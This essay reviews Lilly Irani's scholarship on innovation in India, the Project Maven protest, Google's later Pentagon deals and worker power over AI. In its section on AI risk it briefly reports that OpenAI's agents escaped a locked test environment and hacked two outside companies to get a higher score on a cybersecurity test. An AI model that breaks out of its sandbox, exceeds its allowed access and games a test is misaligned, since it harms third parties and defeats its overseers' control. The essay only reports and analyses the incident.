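The book's larger argument begins with the division between innovators and everyone else. Irani compares three advisers to Indian governments with very different politics. Arvind Subramanian, an economist, put his faith in business leaders and highly educated engineers. Sam Pitroda, who had led a government program to bring telephones to rural India, wanted engineers to go to villagers and solve their problems. Anil Gupta, a management professor and follower of Gandhi, walked through the countryside looking for village inventors. All three expected a few people to invent things and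 many others to benefit.

According to Irani, these others can take part as customers for the product, workers who make and maintain it, or sources of ideas. At the studio, Irani filmed a woman quickly washing a staircase so that she could dry dishes on it. Kritika, one of the designers, was delighted with the clip and said the team could watch it again whenever they ran out of inspiration.

But the people who provided inspiration did not decide what the studio made. In an excerpt published by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Irani describes interviewees who said they needed filters to remove fluoride from their water, since too much of it damages teeth and bones. The designers and the charity they worked with treated the need as a "perception". The designers' empathy was apparently sincere, but it didn't oblige them to do what people asked. Activists in the region worked on fluoride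 poisoning, but neither the designers nor Irani suggested going beyond the client's instructions to work with them. Irani writes that her own failure to think of it haunts her.

A large part of Irani's complaint is that the people who drank the water had no say in whether fluoride filters were worth the money. That objection holds even if the filters were too expensive and, as a funder might reply, no project can meet every need.

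Finally, Irani concludes that entrepreneurial citizenship absorbs people's hope and dissatisfaction and redirects them into economic production. Someone who is angry about the water, for example, can join a protest or pitch a project, but the pitch has to present the problem as an opportunity that a company or foundation would want to support. Some promoters of entrepreneurial citizenship wanted roughly this. Indian officials worried that young people without work would turn to unrest, and Hillary Clinton's State Department promoted entrepreneurship abroad partly as a defense against terrorism. The hackathon illustrates Irani's conclusion poorly, though, because it absorbed plenty of hope but produced almost nothing of economic value, apart from a health contract on which two participants later worked together.

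### Who gets to be an innovator

One chapter is called "Can the Subaltern Innovate?", after Gayatri Spivak's essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" In postcolonial studies, the subaltern are people with so little power that a society's main institutions hear them only through others or not at all. Irani assumes that such people invent things and asks who decides which inventions count.

The book includes a photograph from rural Andhra Pradesh of a metal water pot and a reused plastic bottle wrapped in wet cloth to keep the water cool. Indians might call this *jugaad*, a workaround. A design studio that sold the same idea to a foundation might call it innovation. Irani argues that caste, class, gender and region affect which label people use, and that innovation is therefore partly a matter of recognition.

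This is surely right about prestige, but some of the distinctions people draw are practical. A cooler that a factory can make cheaply for a million households can serve far more people than a single wrapped bottle, whoever designed it. Whether the person who first wrapped the bottle should share in the profits is a separate question worth asking.

In *Design Thinking* (Irani, 2019), she makes a related argument about designers in the West. Design thinking treats design as a way of reasoning with empathy about what people need, which executives can use to plan products and services. Irani traces its rise to the mid-2000s, when American designers faced growing competition from abroad. Even if someone in Asia could draw a product for less, Silicon Valley's designers could still claim the empathy and judgment to decide what a company should make. She argues that they defined their creativity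 by contrast with Asians and machines, and so defended white designers' place at the top of the global hierarchy of labor.

Her Delhi fieldwork gives this some support. Google saw Indian designers as translators rather than authors, and European designers accused them of imitation when their work did not look Indian enough. But teaching a method to everyone is an odd way to protect a privileged profession. A social worker in Ahmedabad told Irani that design thinking was ideal for the very poor children she taught, because it required no materials and anyone could do it. Irani objected that the method ignores the violence oppressed people may face when they try to improve their conditions, a serious criticism but separate from the claim that it protects a profession.

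Her original argument may still hold if Western firms keep control of the method and of the money from teaching it. The Gates Foundation paid IDEO, a design firm in Palo Alto, to publish three guides to innovating for people who live on less than $2 a day.

### How far the evidence reaches

Some academics told Irani that she should have studied a smaller city or the countryside, the "real India". She answers in the conversation with Kelty that development has become a financial opportunity for private companies, and that understanding this requires studying the relatively elite people who work in it. This is a good reason to study a design studio, but a study of one cannot show how many Indians share its staff's outlook. Her account of the country as a whole relies mainly on laws, plans and speeches, which are better evidence of what leaders wanted from citizens than of how citizens responded.

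Research elsewhere suggests that DevDesign's methods were not unusual. *How Methods Make Designers*, by Avle, Lindtner and Williams, describes politicians, investors and designers around the world promoting Silicon Valley's approach as a way to empower nations as well as individuals. But the effects may vary. In *Staging the Hackathon* (2017), Beltrán, who did fieldwork in Mexico between 2013 and 2016, found participants using hackathons to build solidarity, which is close to what Irani thought the Delhi event left out.

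Irani's evidence is weakest on whether entrepreneurial projects help the poor. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she calls the approach "hopeful but ultimately ineffective". She saw projects fail, including one for a water filter that nobody wanted. But she did not take a representative sample of projects or measure what they did for their users, and she did not judge state planning or social movements by the same standard. A good filter can keep a family healthy even if its maker is mainly interested in profit.

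Madanmohan Rao draws a milder lesson in *Development Dialogue* (2019), a favorable review for The Book Review India. He reads the book as a warning that startups alone may not solve India's problems, and that governments and big business should not use them to avoid their own responsibilities. Irani's evidence supports this reading well, and the reading allows that some projects can do good.

She isn't opposed to design itself, either. She told Kelty about a professor who said that the way to design toilets for a village was to move there and keep adjusting them for ten years. Investors and foundations usually want something they can copy quickly in many places. She pointed out that the Indian state already has local workers who could adapt a design to each area.

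### What Irani would do instead

In *Encountering Innovation, Countering Innovation*, Irani (2023) declines to offer a program. She thinks academics shouldn't tell people what to do about a problem, even when asked, because the answer should come from a democratic process. She had also lost faith in advising the powerful. For a decade, universities, government bodies and the International Labour Organization had invited her to discuss the future of work, but conditions on MTurk had not improved.

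The essay's main example is an AI project in San Diego, where Irani lives. In 2017 the city borrowed $30 million to install more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and microphones, and used AI to turn the recordings into data. Supporters said that entrepreneurs could use the data to address problems from public safety to hunger, and Irani's university helped hold hackathons. The police became the main users. In 2019 Khalid Alexander, a community organizer, helped bring together a coalition of racial justice activists, civil libertarians and people who disliked wasteful spending. Irani joined its steering committee, and the campaign cut off the streetlights' funding. By 2023 a new mayor wanted to restart them, while a youth center and mental health services that residents had asked for still had no money.

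The campaign shows that slow work across political differences can stop a project. Irani also thinks block parties and programs to defuse violent disputes make neighborhoods safer. That is plausible, but she gives no figures, so we can't tell from this example what the city should have funded.

Pfotenhauer (2023), in *From "More Innovation" to "Better Innovation"?*, an essay in the same collection, sees a new interest in criticism among innovation policymakers. Irani has noticed it too, but expects companies and their lobbyists to block anything that costs them much unless organized workers and communities apply pressure.

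She does endorse one general principle, the freedom to copy and adapt existing technology, which she calls "rights of creation", a phrase she takes from Ivan da Costa Marques. In the 1980s a Brazilian company called Unitron built a computer that could run Apple's software, and Apple lobbied Brazil to change its laws to make the machine illegal. India once allowed engineers to work out new ways of making existing drugs, then restricted this in the early 2000s to satisfy the World Trade Organization. In such cases people mostly wanted what others already had, and telling them to innovate was no help. For medicines the poor cannot afford, the freedom to copy is an attractive alternative. But somebody has to develop a drug before anyone can copy it, and Irani does not explain who would pay for that.

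## Worker power: what Irani's work says about AI ethics, risk and governance

In May 2018, Irani, Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro wrote an open letter asking Google to leave Project Maven, a US military program that applied machine learning to drone video. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro co-founded, released the letter. Suchman studies science and technology at Lancaster University, and Asaro teaches media studies at the New School.

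### The Project Maven letter

Maven's software marked objects of interest in drone footage for human analysts to examine. Google supplied open-source machine-learning software and engineering help. The military had already tried the system with a small drone in the Middle East. It planned to use it next with the larger Predator and Reaper drones, and eventually with a set of cameras that could watch an entire town.

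Google's employees were the first to object to the Maven contract. More than 3,100 signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and about a dozen resigned. The academics supported them in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which asked Google to end the contract and to commit not to develop military technology or let armed forces use the personal data it had collected. It also asked Google to pledge to have no involvement in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, and to support a ban on them.

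Their main reason was that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing. The United States sometimes attacked people because their behavior, seen from the air, resembled that of militants, and it had counted adult men as militants by default. Irani and her co-authors argued that more accurate image recognition would not solve this, because perfectly identifying a man beside a truck would not establish whether anyone had the right to kill him.

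They also expected that commanders would cut back human review once they came to trust the software, and noted that the Defense Department already planned to put image analysis on armed drones. They worried that Google might combine its users' emails, calendars and photographs with military surveillance. They objected that a company with users worldwide had begun serving one country's military without any public debate.

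The argument about targeted killing is the strongest, because the United States was already carrying out such killings. The letter also said that drones that kill automatically were "just a short step away", but that was a prediction, and Google maintained that its own contribution was not for offensive use. The worry about personal data was even more speculative, since the letter offered no evidence that Google intended to share any.

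At least 260 academics and researchers had signed the letter by the day it was published. Later that week, Asaro, Suchman and Irani counted more than 700 in their *Guardian* article, *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, and by June 25 there were 1,179. The signatories included Noam Chomsky and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who later became one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publicized the letter and invited readers to sign it.

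### Google's promise and what became of it

On June 1 a Google executive reportedly told employees that the company would not renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to the protest inside the company. The academics' letter may have helped, but it came after the employees' petition, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the employees' protest.

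A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics, they ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The protesters had won much of what they asked for, but Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out the following year, and Pichai said the company would go on working with armed forces in other ways.

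Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. An employee could have shown that a weapon was on the old list, but it is much harder to prove that oversight was not "appropriate".

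In April 2026 more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Hours later, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The agreement apparently includes limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Google has little power to enforce these limits. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, it cannot veto what the government does with the models and must adjust their safety settings when the government asks.

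Fortune (2026) contrasts this with 2018, when Google's management backed down. Internal objections may still have some influence. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Competition may be one reason for the difference. Critics of the 2018 protest pointed out that if Google refused the work, a rival would take it. By the time Google signed in 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already made similar deals. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration had responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a joint letter under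 the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Organizing across companies is a sensible response to competition between them, but it did not prevent Google's deal.

### Nice people and bad decisions

In a 2018 Business Insider interview about Maven, Irani recalled working on Google's search history, the record of what each user had looked up. A project manager told her that privacy was "kind of like boiling a frog". People would panic if the company went too fast, but would get used to small changes. Irani did not feel she could challenge the manager. She did not accuse her former colleagues of bad intentions, and she thinks many of them also wanted to discuss the company's moral responsibilities but did not know how.

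She attributed this to managers at Google facing the same financial pressures as managers elsewhere. She said Google was full of "super nice, very intelligent people", and that it was a sign of danger that such people could end up contributing to unaccountable killing. If decent people produce the harm, hiring better people won't prevent it, so one has to look at who makes the decisions and what they stand to gain. The well-meaning Delhi designers who passed over the fluoride filters are another example.

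A remark remembered after more than ten years is weak evidence about a whole company. The events after 2018 support her better, because Google changed its principles when its leaders changed their view of military work, and the employees who disagreed had no vote.

Irani said Google should always listen to its workers, but she didn't conclude that they should have the final say. She said society needed a much wider debate about AI weapons, which neither Google nor the military should settle. A wider debate matters because workers and the people affected by a technology are often different groups. The engineers who signed the Maven petition could at least threaten to resign, but people living under the drones had no such leverage over Google, which is one argument for the treaty that Irani and her co-authors wanted.

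### Research on the workers' side

By 2025 Irani was speaking more directly about who should control AI. She called her talk at ACM Collective Intelligence, an academic conference, *Who is Steering AI? From Tech Oligarchs to Worker Power*. At a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, she spoke about research that could help people act together to shape algorithms, data and AI. Taxi drivers do this, for example, when they all decline low fares to force an app to raise the price.

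In the abstract of the second talk, *Deepening Worker Power Over AI*, Irani (2025) proposes four principles for researchers: relationality, response-ability, accountability and generosity. The abstract does not define them, but her earlier work suggests what they mean. Relationality presumably means building lasting relationships with workers instead of collecting data and leaving. The hyphen in response-ability, a spelling common in feminist studies of science, stresses the ability to respond. If drivers need someone to analyze their pay records, a researcher should be able to do it or find somebody who can. A researcher is accountable when workers can question and correct the research, as a Turkopticon organizer did when reviewing Irani's chapter. Generosity would include sharing money, skills and credit even when no publication will result.

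These are good rules for academics, but they do not explain how workers would govern an AI system. Irani takes up that question in a longer essay written with five others, *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry*. In it, Brophy, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe research that workers do, alone or with academics, for use in their own disputes. They are openly anticapitalist and take the idea from Italian researchers who studied factories with workers in the 1960s and 1970s.

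Workers might begin by finding out who their colleagues are. An MTurk worker known as Clickhappier gathered academic surveys of the site, many of them behind paywalls, and found that most workers had been to college. Workers can also investigate the software that manages them. An Uber driver sees only her own fares, so she cannot compare her pay with other drivers'. In 2021 Rideshare Drivers United, a Californian group, pooled drivers' data through an app, and a think tank calculated that median take-home pay was $6.20 an hour.

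Research can also show workers where a company is vulnerable. Amazon can reroute orders around a closed warehouse, so a strike at one site does little damage. In 2021 Italian workers struck across the whole chain, from call centers to delivery, and found that drivers were the bottleneck. Their stoppage held up tens of thousands of orders in Milan alone. Canadian workers have been mapping Amazon's warehouses for similar weak points, though this has not yet led to any action.

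Most of the stoppages in the essay come from delivery and ride-hailing, and none involves data workers holding up an AI system. A courier has to deliver a parcel to a particular house in Milan, whereas a company can send a batch of images to another country in seconds. Brophy and colleagues credit Turkopticon with one concession at MTurk, where Amazon began showing workers what share of jobs each requester had paid for, but they don't explain how they know Turkopticon caused the change.

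The essay is also the clearest source for Irani's view of AI ethics as technology companies practice it. She and her co-authors point out that these companies fund think tanks, university chairs and their own ethics teams, and that Google fired researchers who criticized its AI. Such money can influence which questions researchers ask, even if they conduct each study honestly. Irani and her co-authors argue that researchers should give up the claim to objectivity and side with workers. They even say that "only knowledge from below" can fully grasp workers' power.

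That goes too far. Benson and colleagues, as outsiders, could see that the worst requesters still found workers, which Turkopticon's users could hardly have learned from their own experience. Taking sides also makes it harder to persuade a regulator. One estimate of drivers' pay in Toronto, C$6.37 an hour, was based on 96 weekly statements submitted by drivers, who may have been more likely to submit one after a bad week. The estimate may still be right, but the campaign needs people outside it to check the figure.

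### What her work implies about AI risk

Irani does not appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The Maven letter comes closest when it warns about drones that kill "without human supervision or meaningful human control", but the danger there is that officers will choose to give up control, not that a machine will take it.

After the Center for AI Safety declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, other critics argued in a Noema essay that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Irani's criticisms of the industry do not commit her to that view, but they do suggest some questions about AI risk, although she has not put them in these terms.

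One question is who decides what counts as a risk. In San Diego, the streetlights' supporters saw useful data where their opponents saw surveillance. A company that tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but never asks how its contractors treat their staff, has likewise chosen which harms to look for. Yet unlike a camera on a lamppost, the dangers of AI are often invisible to the people they threaten. A resident cannot tell by chatting with a model whether it could break into a computer network, so experts are needed to estimate how likely that is. But a data worker's opinion should count as much as an engineer's in deciding how much risk is worth taking, and for whose benefit.

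Her work on hidden labor also raises the question of who labels the material that makes AI safer. Somebody usually has to read or watch a lot of abusive material to teach a filter to recognize it. The CWA report on American data workers mentions African content moderators who make social media safer "at great personal cost". Working conditions could also affect safety. If a requester paid only for answers that matched the majority's, a worker who noticed a danger the others had missed would lose money by reporting it. A company that checked its safety labels this way would teach its filter to miss the same dangers. This problem matters less as models take over more of the labeling, but somebody still has to decide whether the models' labels are right.

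Google's employees could object to the deal in 2026, but they could not stop it. The American Association of University Professors wants people on campuses to have the power to refuse. Its *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (2026) proposes an elected board of faculty, staff and students with access to every stage of buying educational technology and a veto over its use. This is not Irani's proposal, but it would give the people affected more than a chance to comment.

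Many AI safety researchers would reply that none of this makes a system safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The agents could have escaped in the same way even if OpenAI's employees had owned the company and elected its managers. Preventing such escapes takes secure test environments, monitoring and a better understanding of why models behave as they do. Employees might even vote to take more risks, since their jobs and shares depend on the company's success.

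This reply is correct, but workers still have a role. An engineer who thinks a test environment is insecure can do more about it if her managers cannot fire her for saying so. The same protection would help a labeler who notices an instruction to ignore threats.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer and the easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control over the AI itself. This is a harder problem for Irani, whose work is mostly about power held by too few people, where the natural remedy is to share it. If a technology would let any small group do enormous damage, sharing it more widely could make matters worse. People would need collective power to restrict the technology as well as to use it. Irani's approach can accommodate this, since the Maven letter did ask for restriction, but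 worker ownership or open access would not be enough.

It is possible to take both present and future harms seriously. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they do, but complain that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need regulating. The complaint is reasonable because regulators have limited time, but one can argue about how to divide that time without dismissing either kind of harm.

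### The employees who asked for brakes

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of making better ones. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 by July 29 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026).

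The letter is good evidence that workers' collective action is compatible with concern about advanced AI. More than a thousand workers acted together because of what future systems might do. They wanted the means to slow down to exist before anyone needed them, since governments and rival companies could hardly improvise an agreement in an emergency. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

The 2026 letter was a very different kind of protest from Maven. In 2018 employees asked their company to give up a contract its managers wanted, and some resigned. The signatories in 2026 included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Managers and staff may simply have agreed, which is no reason to doubt the signatures. But worker power, in Irani's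 sense, is the ability to change an employer's decision, and a letter the employer supports is not evidence of that ability. Google's employees had tried and failed to change their employer's decision on the Pentagon deal three months earlier.

The signatories were also among the best-placed workers in AI. Irani's work suggests asking who would get to use the brakes once they are built. The signatories looked to the US government, which data workers in Kenya or Venezuela cannot vote for.
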